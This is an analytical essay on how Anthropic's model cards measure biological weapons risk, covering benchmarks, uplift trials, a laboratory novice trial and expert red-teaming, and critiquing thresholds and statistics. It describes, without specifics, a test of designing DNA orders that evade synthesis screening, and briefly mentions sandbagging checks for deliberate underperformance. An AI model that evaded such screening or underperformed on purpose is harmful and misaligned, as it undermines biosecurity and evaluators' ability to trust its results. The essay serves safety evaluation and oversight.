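VCT tests troubleshooting. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page on a site that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, describes 322 questions, each presenting an experiment and asking what went wrong or what to do next. The answers are hard to find by searching the web. Anthropic uses the most difficult version, in which a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. Experts average 22.1%, which is better than it looks, because a blind guess would be right only once in 32 times if a question had five statements.

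Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten that average, and Anthropic had released it under ASL-2. When Opus 4 scored slightly higher, Anthropic called the test saturated and discounted the result. It was right to treat the result as weak evidence of danger, because a model it had judged safe enough for ASL-2 had also passed. But the same facts could also mean that Anthropic had underestimated Sonnet 3.7, and it gives no argument against that reading in the card. Anthropic could have kept the test somewhat useful by raising the threshold, for instance to the score of the best experts. Instead it stopped treating VCT as a rule-out and kept reporting the scores.

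The weapons-knowledge questions have the opposite problem, because failing the test is poor grounds for a rule-out. Deloitte staff wrote the questions, and in summer 2024 three groups of people answered them: novices with science degrees, people with degrees in the relevant field, and experts with doctorates in it. To reach the threshold, a model has to do at least as well as the experts on more than 80% of the questions. If the standard on each question is the experts' average mark, a typical expert would meet it about half the time. Anthropic correctly describes the score of 17 out of 33 as well below the threshold of concern, but on this assumption an ordinary expert would score about the same. A model that knew as much as an ordinary expert might therefore fail this test and still greatly help someone with basic training.

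Anthropic is cautious about these scores because people mark the answers and the marks vary. Opus 4 scored no higher than Sonnet 4 and slightly lower than two older models, although it was stronger in most of the other biology tests. Either the marking is too inconsistent to show the improvement, or the models had stopped improving in this kind of knowledge.

Companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences. The DNA screening test, also by SecureBio, measures whether a model can design DNA that evades those checks and would still assemble. Every model could produce designs that met one requirement or the other, but none produced a design that met both. The Claude 4 card also shows the newer models doing worse than older ones on one of the six scoring criteria, which Anthropic attributed to differences in how they approach laboratory techniques. Three months later, Anthropic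 disclosed that an error had made the card's scores wrong for that criterion and one other, so at least part of the drop may never have happened. The corrected scores did not change the overall result.

LAB-Bench comes from FutureHouse, a research organisation, and covers reading scientific figures, understanding protocols, handling DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. Opus 4 fell well short of people only on the figures. The threshold requires human-level performance on all four sets, so this result kept the model below it. Anthropic ran these questions without search or bioinformatics tools, although it gave models such tools in other tests. A realistic attacker would have them, so the scores probably understate how much the model could help an attacker.

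For CBRN-4, the creative biology questions offered only weak evidence, since SecureBio expected human experts to score about 10% and Sonnet 3.7 had already scored 41%. The computational tasks have clearer thresholds. Faculty, a British AI company that helped build the tasks, and other outside partners proposed two thresholds for each. A model that scores below the lower threshold clearly can't do the task, and one that scores above the upper threshold can. About half of the Claude 4 models' attempts at one task scored above the lower threshold, as did a substantial number at another. Because models could look up or remember some of the answers, Anthropic gave the high scores less weight. That is fair, but the availability of answers also makes the test less useful for tracking the next model.

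### From Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Opus 4.6

Over the following nine months, Claude models used up most of the room that these tests had left.

| Test | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.845 | 0.79 |
| Virology task 2 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.912 | 0.90 |
| VCT (experts 0.221) | above experts | 0.429 | 0.477 | 0.483 |
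| LAB-Bench, protocols | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.907 | dropped |
| LAB-Bench, DNA sequences | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.852 | dropped |
| LAB-Bench, cloning | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.758 | dropped |
| LAB-Bench, figures | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.692 | dropped |
| Weapons-knowledge questions | 17 of 33 | no result | no result | dropped |
| Creative biology | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.524 | 0.603 |
| Computational tasks past the lower bound | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

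The policy did not require new tests for Opus 4.1, a small update to Opus 4, but Anthropic ran the automated ones voluntarily. The results show that the scores are noisy and that differences of a few hundredths in the table mean little. Opus 4.1 scored 0.05 lower than Opus 4 on virology task 2, although the models are very similar, and a repeat run of Opus 4 on creative biology gave 0.47 instead of 0.45.

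A change in reporting may also explain part of the rise between the summer and November. Anthropic had previously published mostly the final model's scores, but for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 it published the highest score that any snapshot reached, which favours the later models in a comparison.

The gains in Opus 4.5 were too large to be noise. It scored above 80% on both virology tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done the same shortly before, scoring 0.89 and 0.88. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic claims that Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 on both tasks, but by its own figures Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on task 1. The error did not affect the safeguards, because Opus 4.5 was going to have ASL-3 protection in any case. Once a company has accepted the stronger standard, a finding that the model needs it adds no further burden.

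According to the same Anthropic card, even passing a rule-in test doesn't determine a model's safety level, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide based on all the evidence together. No automated score therefore obliges the company to conclude that a model is dangerous, though the company still bears the burden of proof.

Starting with Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped using LAB-Bench and the weapons-knowledge questions as weapons tests. Anthropic explains that the tests it dropped had saturated during the assessment of Opus 4.5 and could no longer rule a capability in or out. This is true of three of the four LAB-Bench sets, on which Opus 4.5 scored above the human baseline. On the figures set it still scored below the baseline, even with a new tool that let it enlarge part of an image, so it had not passed the test by the original threshold. It is harder to judge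 whether the weapons-knowledge questions had saturated, because the Opus 4.5 card lists them among its tests but reports no score. The last published result was 17 against a threshold of 27, and readers can't check whether any model ever came close to the threshold.

The creative biology scores are an example of the frog-boiling that Anthropic had warned about, in which small increases add up to a large one. From Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.603 in four steps, each smaller than the margin of error on the first score. Parity with Sonnet 3.7 had served as weak evidence against CBRN-4, but by February 2026 that parity was gone. Biology PhDs who had tried a subset of the questions averaged 14%, less than a quarter of Opus 4.6's score. Anthropic acknowledged a substantial increase this time, but the test had no pass mark, so the increase had no set consequence.

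Results changed most abruptly on the six computational tasks. Opus 4.5 passed the lower bound on the same three as earlier models. Opus 4.6 passed it on all six, so these tasks could no longer help rule out CBRN-4 capability. Anthropic concluded that its automated tests for CBRN-4 were "largely saturated" and based its determination mainly on red-teaming and trials with people.

That left DNA screening as the only CBRN-3 test on which Opus 4.6 missed the threshold, and Anthropic had changed that threshold. Under the old rule, a model reached it by designing a working DNA order for one pathogen that evaded several screening methods. Under the new rule, concern is low if the model can evade at least one method for all ten pathogens, and high if it can evade every method for at least one pathogen. Evading every method is harder than evading several, so a model needs more ability to reach high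 concern than it needed to reach the old threshold. The card doesn't explain the change. The two earlier cards reported that no model could do both halves of the task, but the Opus 4.6 card reported only that none could do so "reliably".

### New tests, and what replaced the old ones

As the old tests for CBRN-4 became too easy, Anthropic introduced new ones, but some were too easy from the start. With Opus 4.5 it added a test of bioinformatics, the processing of raw genetic data to answer biological questions, using workflows that experts took from published papers. Anthropic reasoned that if Claude can't speed up experts at basic tasks, it is unlikely to give much help to a state programme. But Opus 4.5 scored 0.732 on the questions that people had also tried, against 0.623 for experts with relevant doctorates, so the test could not rule out such help even in the first card to report it.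 Anthropic called this an early signal and judged the gain over the experts too modest to indicate that Claude would significantly accelerate research.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used BioMysteryBench, a test of general computational biology, and the model again beat the human experts. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists BioMysteryBench among the ordinary life-science benchmarks, where a high score is a selling point. The skill it tests is relevant to both safety and usefulness, as Anthropic said when it adopted the test.

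Anthropic revised its tests again for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It kept the virology tasks, VCT and DNA screening as tests of help with known weapons, which the new policy calls CB-1. The model remained strong on all of them except DNA screening, where it did worse than both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Because Mythos Preview was more capable overall, the sandbagging checks are meant to investigate drops like this, though a change of approach or chance could also cause one.

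Anthropic dropped both of the older CBRN-4 tests. It judged that red-teaming had superseded the creative biology questions, and it withdrew the computational tasks over "new concerns with task specifications and scorer implementations". If the scoring was faulty, some earlier models may have failed because of it, and Anthropic had used those failures as evidence that the models were safe. Version 2.2 of the policy required staff to check for this kind of error.

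Anthropic adds that these tests had played only a very limited role in earlier releases. That is accurate for Opus 4.6 but hard to reconcile with the Claude 4 card, in which the evidence against CBRN-4 consisted of the creative biology questions, the computational tasks and two days of questioning by one expert. The card's summary of that evidence lists the two automated tests first. The Opus 4.5 card also cites the low scores on the computational tasks among the reasons for ruling out ASL-4.

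The replacement is a harder test, in which the model has to predict how biological sequences will function and then design better ones. Anthropic based the human benchmark on top performers in the American labour market. Mythos Preview was the first model to come close to leading experts at both prediction and design, and Anthropic took this as a sign that it could significantly help teams that already had a little experimental data. Anthropic still judged the model to be below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, because red-teamers and trial participants had found it weak at open-ended research. By this point, an automated score near the top of the human range could add to concern about a model but did not decide whether it had reached a threshold.

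In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described its conclusion on CB-2 as much less clear than for previous models. The September card has two automated tests for CB-2. One covers modelling and designing RNA sequences, and the other covers predicting how well variants of the shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, package their contents. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It now describes the CB-2 threshold as functionally replacing rare expert talent, which covers much more than modelling sequences well.

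### What the scores can show about real weapons work

Much laboratory skill, such as noticing that a culture looks wrong, is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and find hard to write down. Anthropic says it is uncertain how much this knowledge matters compared with theory. The experts it surveyed generally thought tacit knowledge was important, but some thought people overstate it as a barrier. If the barrier is high, a model could score very well on every test above and still be unable to help a novice complete the work. The high scores are more worrying if the barrier is low, because the written tests then capture most of what matters. Anthropic has funded longer studies of the question and, in the meantime, relies on a probabilistic model to estimate real-world risk.

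Besides leaving out physical lab work, multiple-choice tests present a problem that someone has already noticed and described accurately, with the right answer among the options. A novice alone in a laboratory would have to notice and describe the problem before a model could help. But a real user can send more photographs, ask again and report what happened, so a conversation may help more than a single answer does. A VCT score above the expert average shows that the model has the knowledge, but it doesn't show how much of it a user could obtain and apply.

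The virology tasks are closer to the real threat because they involve many steps and require the model to produce a plan. When the model fails, Anthropic also looks at whether the cause was a gap in knowledge, weak long-term reasoning or trouble with the software. But nobody carries out the plan. As an invented example, suppose a project has ten steps and the instructions for each work nine times in ten. The chance that all ten work at the first attempt is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the people involved can tell when a step has failed and try it once more, each step works 99% of the time and the whole project about 90%. Whether the same instructions are likely to succeed can therefore depend on the patience, money and judgement of the people following them, which no automated test measures.

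The CBRN-4 tests measure skill with weapons less directly. SecureBio wrote its creative questions about harmless organisms so that the test would not produce dangerous knowledge. This precaution is sensible, but the results are then relevant only if skill with harmless biology tracks skill with weapons. Anthropic accepts that a poor score is evidence against a model's ability to help with novel weapons, and that nobody knows what score would be evidence for it.

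Finally, the thresholds concern how much a model adds to what people can do, which Anthropic measures against the tools available in 2023. A model's score doesn't include that comparison. Facts that a search engine could have supplied in 2023 count as much as facts that only the model can provide, except in a test like VCT that deliberately avoids searchable facts. In the weapons-knowledge test, Anthropic treats the model as a stand-in for an "uplifted novice", which assumes that the novice can draw out, understand and trust everything the model knows. Anthropic can test that assumption only by having people use the model.

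## Controlled trials of how much a model helps people

In an uplift trial, two groups of people attempt the same task, one with a model and one without, and specialists grade the results. Both CBRN thresholds concern how much a model helps people, so these trials are the most direct evidence in the cards. They are also slow and expensive, and few companies had published any by mid-2025. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, found that only Anthropic had published one.

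### The weapons-planning trial

For the Claude 4 card, Anthropic had people write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It recruited them through the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor, and gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days. The control group could use only basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude without its safeguards. They could turn on a research tool and extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering, but Anthropic gave them no hints on how to use any of it. Deloitte marked the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps to a weapon.

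| Group | Average score | Ratio to control | Gain over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | | |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 | 17 points |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 | 38 points |

(Dividing the rounded averages gives 1.68 and 2.52. Anthropic presumably divided the unrounded ones.)

Anthropic set its limit for acceptable risk at a ratio of 2.8, and its threshold for significant added risk at a ratio of 5 or a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 both scored below 2.8. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the bar for ASL-3, but that Opus 4 was close enough to the limit that it could not rule ASL-3 out. Whether these different conclusions are justified depends on how precisely such a small trial can measure a ratio.

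### How precise the ratios are

Anthropic does not define the ± figures in the card or give the exact size of each group. Suppose that they are standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread, and that each group had nine people. The standard error of a group's average, roughly how much the average would vary if Anthropic repeated the trial, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size. That is 13/3 ≈ 4.33 points for the control and Opus 4 groups and 11/3 ≈ 3.67 for the Sonnet 4 group. The relative error of the ratio then combines the relative errors of the two averages:

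Opus 4: √((4.33/63)² + (4.33/25)²) ≈ 0.186

Sonnet 4: √((3.67/42)² + (4.33/25)²) ≈ 0.194

A 95% range extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate:

Opus 4: 2.52 × (1 ± 1.96 × 0.186) ≈ 1.6 to 3.4

Sonnet 4: 1.68 × (1 ± 1.96 × 0.194) ≈ 1.0 to 2.3

The range for Opus 4 includes the 2.8 limit and the range for Sonnet 4 ends below it, which matches Anthropic's decision to treat the two models differently. Anthropic published no such calculation, so this is a reconstruction, and it depends on what the ± figures mean. If they are 95% margins, Sonnet 4's range reaches about 2.7, just below the limit. If they are standard errors, it reaches about 3.6, and the trial could not have ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 either.

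Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group. If its members had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been exactly 2.8, with no change in what the model did. A slightly bigger trial would not have been enough to bring the whole range for Opus 4 below 2.8. If the averages had stayed the same, that would have taken about 100 people in each group. Anthropic was therefore right not to treat 2.53 as a pass. But it had set no rule for how close to the limit a result could be and still pass, so the next borderline result would again require judgement.

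The small size of the groups is little reason to doubt that the models helped at least somewhat. On the same assumptions, the 38-point gain with Opus 4 is about six times its standard error, and the 17-point gain with Sonnet 4 is about three times.

A separate weakness of the Sonnet 4 result is that it probably understates how much the released model would help. Anthropic ran that arm of the trial on an earlier snapshot that was "likely less capable" than the model it released. It called the results initial and planned more testing, but did not expect that testing to change its decision. The gap between 1.70 and 2.8 leaves some room for a stronger final model.

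### Thresholds that no score could reach

The control group averaged 25%, so a perfect score in the assisted group would have given a ratio of 4 and a raw uplift of 0.75. Anthropic's thresholds for significant added risk were a ratio of 5 and a raw uplift of 0.8. If those thresholds are taken literally, the trial could not have shown that the model had the capability, however good the model was.

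The mismatch goes back to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, published earlier in 2025. In that card, the ratios of 2.8 and 5 apply to a "real-world" uplift trial. Anthropic had pre-registered (fixed in advance) a different standard for written plans. An average of 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capability, and scores below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. The "raw uplift" of 0.8 in the Claude 4 card may well be this 80% average under a misleading name. On that reading, a model could have reached the upper threshold, since 80% is 3.2 times the control score, and Opus 4's 63% fell between the two thresholds.

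Anthropic applied the real-world ratios to written plans "in order to be conservative". It reasons that a text-based trial is a much weaker proxy because it leaves out many of the obstacles a real attacker would face. If such a trial overstates how much a model helps in practice, a model that stays under 2.8 in the trial should also stay under it in practice.

That argument assumes the two ratios measure the same thing, but a rubric that gives partial credit can hide a large change in the chance of success. In the invented ten-step project, every step must work. If a person gets each step right 80% of the time alone and 90% with a model, the average mark rises by a factor of only 1.1, but the chance of getting all ten right rises from 11% to 35%, a factor of more than 3. A ratio of 2.5 in rubric marks could therefore correspond to a much larger or much smaller ratio in completed weapons,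 so using the same limit for both is not clearly cautious.

In the real trial, every participant had at least one critical failure, an error serious enough to make the plan fail. If only complete successes counted, both groups would have scored zero and there would be no ratio to report. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. It contrasts this with a 2023 experiment in which language models made no statistically significant difference to similar attack plans.

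### The earlier trial and the change of rubric

Anthropic tested Sonnet 3.7 on two groups, its own employees and outsiders from Sepal AI, who had 12 hours across two days. The outsiders averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and the employees averaged 27% and 57%. In both groups, the average score with the model was about 2.1 times the average without it. This agreement makes the result more credible than one group's scores would alone, although the assisted scores varied a lot (± 21 and ± 20).

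One employee scored 91%, although even the best plan contained mistakes that would have led to failure. The score illustrates how average uplift could be modest even if a model helped a few people a great deal, and those few are the people who matter for the risk of a catastrophe.

When Anthropic reported the Claude 4 results three months later, it revised the uplift from Sonnet 3.7 from about 2.1 to 1.53 because Deloitte had updated the rubric. The limit stayed at 2.8, although a limit on a ratio has a fixed meaning only while the marking stays the same. If the old rubric would have raised Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5 and exceeded the limit. Outsiders cannot check that assumption, and the new rubric may be the better one.

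### Trials with experts

After Anthropic accepted ASL-3 for its strongest models, it needed trials relevant to CBRN-4, which concerns help for state programmes, so it changed the participants. For Claude Opus 4.5, it asked PhD-level experts to write a step-by-step laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. Deloitte designed the trial and a rubric with 18 possible critical failures.

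Anthropic pre-registered two signs of an important increase in capability: a ratio above 2 in average scores, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures (25% of the 18) in the assisted group. It ran the same exercise for several models, though with different amounts of time.

| Model | Card | Time allowed | Average score | Ratio to control | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4.5 | not given | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
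| Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | 2 days | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | 4 days | 0.61 | not given | 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | not given | 6.6 |

Opus 4.5 fell just short of the ratio of 2. Dividing its assisted score of 0.668 by its ratio of 1.97 gives a control score of about 0.339, so an assisted score of 0.678 would have reached the threshold, a difference of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic described the result as below the threshold and gave no margin of error for the ratio. It had treated a result near the limit as a reason not to rule out the capability for Opus 4, but did not do the same for this much closer result. However, the earlier limit marked where acceptable risk ended, while this one was meant to signal growing ability. Anthropic also called this threshold highly conservative because a single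 critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable.

The extra time also makes the ratio harder to interpret. Anthropic gave both groups four days for Opus 4.5, twice as long as for Opus 4, and correctly compared each assisted group with its own control. But people without a model also do better with more time, and the implied control score rose from about 0.27 to 0.34. A higher control score lowers the largest possible ratio, here from about 3.7 to 3.0, so the same threshold is harder to reach.

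Three months later, Anthropic published different figures for Opus 4.5 without explaining the change. The score fell from 0.668 to 0.61, and the number of failures fell from 5.8 to 5.6. The lower score makes Opus 4.5 less concerning, but the change of 0.058 is nearly six times the shortfall of 0.01, which suggests that the measurement was too unstable to show whether the ratio reached 2.

In the same card, Anthropic lowered the failure threshold from 4.5 to 1.8 (10% of 18) after further analysis and discussions with experts, and it no longer mentioned the ratio. It argued that the new figure better represents the bottlenecks people face when carrying out a complex protocol in the physical world. A rough calculation partly supports this. If the 18 failures were independent and equally likely, a protocol at the new threshold would avoid all of them 0.9^18 ≈ 15% of the time. A protocol at the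 old threshold would do so only 0.75^18 ≈ 0.6% of the time, so almost every such protocol would be useless as written.

However, the old threshold was a warning sign, which is most useful before the danger arrives. A protocol with two or three critical failures might already save a state programme much work if its experts could correct some of the errors.

The change made no difference for Opus 4.6, because its users averaged 6.6 failures, which missed the old threshold too. Anthropic repeated the protocol trial for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and added a second trial based on a catastrophic biology scenario. According to the wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview*, a second-hand summary, people with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures in the protocol trial, against 11.6 for people with only the internet. If the rubric still had 18 possible failures, 4.3 would have met the November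 2025 threshold but fallen well short of the one that replaced it in February.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also tested whether the model could raise good researchers to the level of world-class ones. Anthropic split twenty molecular biologists with doctorates into a group with the model and a group with only the internet. They had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological workflows. Several experts, including former government staff, marked the reports independently. The pre-registered sign of danger required both a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded.

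The assisted group scored about twice as high as the control group, but the graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Requiring complete success is a sensible answer to the problem with ratios of partial marks. Anthropic's comparison with the previous model is a weaker argument. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, but a trial with ten people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations or larger, so it could easily have missed an important improvement.

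### A trial in a working laboratory

In all these trials, participants produced a document. Anthropic also ran a small pilot in a real laboratory in 2024, described in its 2025 post on biorisk. Eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, which it took as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many had supposed. The pilot was too small and its tasks too easy to show much more, and Anthropic agreed to co-sponsor a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio.

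*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial funded by the same two bodies, so this is very probably the study Anthropic meant. The research organisation Active Site ran it, and the funders advised on parts of the design without controlling it. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed samples did not know which group had produced them.

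In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, took part in the eight-week trial at a laboratory in Massachusetts. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The Claude models were the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, with Opus 4.1 added in the last week. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models so that unfamiliarity with them would not bias the comparison.

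The participants worked alone on five tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. The first task was accurate pipetting. The next three formed the core sequence of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The last was measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues gave the participants goals but no protocols, and the participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant chemicals.

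Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The low completion rates left the trial with only a 36% chance, by their estimate, of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

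Other measures lean towards a small benefit:

- **Cell culture.** 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. People with models succeeded about six days earlier.
- **All tasks pooled.** An analysis that Hong and colleagues devised after seeing the data estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.
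- **Partial progress.** On 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the group with models got through.

These measures help reconcile the laboratory result with the planning trial, in which Opus 4 users scored two and a half times as high as the control group. Deloitte gave credit for partly correct plans, and when Hong and colleagues counted partial progress, models helped in the laboratory too, though less. Neither trial shows an advantage when only complete success counts, because all the planners and nearly all the laboratory workers failed.

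Anthropic originally set its limit of 2.8 for a real-world trial, and this trial is much closer to that than any written exercise is. In the pooled model of Hong and colleagues, the ratio for the core sequence is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. On these figures, mid-2025 models, including Opus 4, probably stayed under the limit for novices. That is evidence that ASL-3 was more protection than Opus 4 strictly needed, but Anthropic could not have used it in May 2025 because the trial had not yet begun. The figures also cover only part of the route to a weapon. If a gain of 1.42 applied independently to each of three stages, the total gain would be 1.42³, or about 2.9. The direct estimate for the core sequence does not show gains multiplying this way, but it is too imprecise to rule that out.

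### What written plans leave out

Anthropic says text-based trials leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. Leaving out the first two mostly makes a plan look more dangerous on paper than it is, because even a correct protocol requires someone who can keep cells free of contamination and a supplier willing to sell the ingredients.

The trial by Hong and colleagues measures some of the effect of tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to copy than to describe. Yet more than half the people without models grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because mentors usually teach it in person. This fits what Anthropic saw in its pilot. The tasks that stopped most people were DNA assembly and virus production.

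Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment, chemicals and DNA fragments, so the laboratory trial does not measure access to materials. They also separated the workflow into tasks and simplified some of them, so nobody had to set up a laboratory or run a whole project. A model might help with those jobs too, or fail badly at them.

Short trials can understate the risk because a real attacker may persist for much longer. An attacker with a year can try a plan, see it fail and ask the model why, but a trial participant with two days to write a plan cannot. Participants in the laboratory trial had unlimited attempts over eight weeks, but the time limit may still have mattered, given how much further the assisted group had progressed by the end. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually.

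### Why a null result with older models does not settle the matter

The quality of the models partly limited the participants in 2025. People with models first requested DNA assembly materials sooner than the control group but asked for the right ones about as often, because the models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Later models are much better at sequence design, and a model that made fewer of these errors could raise the success rate at one of the stages that stopped most people.

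Other limits came from the users. Two in five people with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work, and those who used the models most did no better at cell culture than those who used them least. Novices may not know what to ask, and may not recognise a wrong answer. Better models will not automatically remove this problem, although models that prompt users for a photograph or flag a faulty plan without being asked might reduce it. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models, particularly once developers add specialised tools.

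Anthropic's assessment has changed since then. According to *claude fable 5*, which reproduces Anthropic's summary of the June 2026 card, the company thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. This does not conflict with the laboratory finding, which concerned novices rather than more capable attackers. Neither finding measures what a novice could do with a 2026 model. Repeating the laboratory trial would measure this only if the trial were much larger or the tasks easier. If about 6.6% of people succeed without a model, researchers would need roughly 250 to 300 participants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

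## Assessments by biosecurity experts and government testers

In expert red-teaming, specialists in biological weapons question a model for several days and then report on how much it would help an attacker. Unlike a fixed test, they can follow up on the model's answers. When the model proposes a protocol, for example, they can ask what to do if it fails, or insist on a cheaper route. They can also judge whether an attacker would notice and fix a mistake in the model's advice or lose months of work to it. But the result is a written judgement with no pass mark. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic stated that it had set no fixed threshold for either of its two exercises.

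### The two exercises in the Claude 4 card

The first exercise concerned CBRN-3, which covers help for people with basic training. Deloitte staff with extensive biosecurity experience spent three days in long conversations with ordinary and helpful-only versions of Claude. Anthropic asked them to assess whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm.

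They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the route to a biological weapon. It gave more accurate and complete answers on some topics but remained poor on other key steps. Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7, with some improvements but not enough to increase harm. Both new models made critical errors that would have prevented success for "many actors". Others might still have succeeded, and Anthropic doesn't say how skilled they would have to be.

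The second exercise concerned CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state programmes. One expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days discussing weapon design with several helpful-only snapshots. The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but judged Opus 4 about as capable as a helpful-only Sonnet 3.7, which was far from the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was unlikely to help experts to a substantially concerning degree.

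Several of Anthropic's outside red-teamers thought Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested, while the one expert in the second exercise saw no overall advance on Sonnet 3.7. Both could be right, because a model can get much better at explaining known methods without getting better at inventing new ones. But with only one person in the second exercise, nobody can tell whether the findings differ because of the tasks or just because of the assessors.

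Besides their work over these three days, Deloitte's staff wrote the weapons-knowledge questions, helped develop the virology tasks and marked the plans in the uplift trial, so they contributed to four of the seven kinds of evidence on CBRN-3. Three of those four (the red-teaming, the trial and the virology tasks) showed the clearest differences between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. If Deloitte's specialists were wrong about which steps are hardest, the same mistake could have affected all three, so the agreement between them is weaker support than it looks. Anthropic also doesn't mention whether the red-teamers knew which model they were questioning. If they did, expecting the larger model to be more dangerous may have influenced their findings.

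### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Anthropic relied on governments to assess the weapons that its own tests left out. It drew on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute for its view of chemical risks, but the Claude 4 card includes none of the findings.

For radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. A private company could hardly do this work alone, because much of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers is secret. Anthropic dates the formal partnership to February 2024 in the card, but to April 2024 in an announcement about work with the national laboratories. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported the tests in November 2024 and quoted an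 NNSA official who called the agency's expertise "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". According to Firstpost's *Anthropic working with US Department of Energy's nuclear specialists*, the project was due to run until February 2025 and include the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that staff from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) red-teamed Claude models for a year in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of indicators for telling worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it to build defences.

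The partnership has thus helped Anthropic build safeguards, but it gives readers very little information for checking an ASL determination. Anthropic receives only high-level results, so it can't examine the agency's reasoning in detail, and readers can't even see the agency's conclusion.

For Opus 4, this made little difference to the choice between ASL-2 and ASL-3, because the biological evidence had already led Anthropic to ASL-3. It matters more for Sonnet 4, because Anthropic had to rule out CBRN-3 for every kind of weapon to keep that model at ASL-2, but concluded only that it remained below the thresholds for "bioweapons-related capabilities".

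### The American and British AI institutes

The two institutes also tested Opus 4 itself before its release, for CBRN, cyber and autonomous capabilities. Anthropic described their assessments as independent and promised both institutes a minimally redacted copy of its capability report. The card mentions the joint testing only for Opus 4 and gives none of the institutes' findings. The release doesn't show whether either institute objected, because the policy leaves the decision with Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer whatever the testers conclude.

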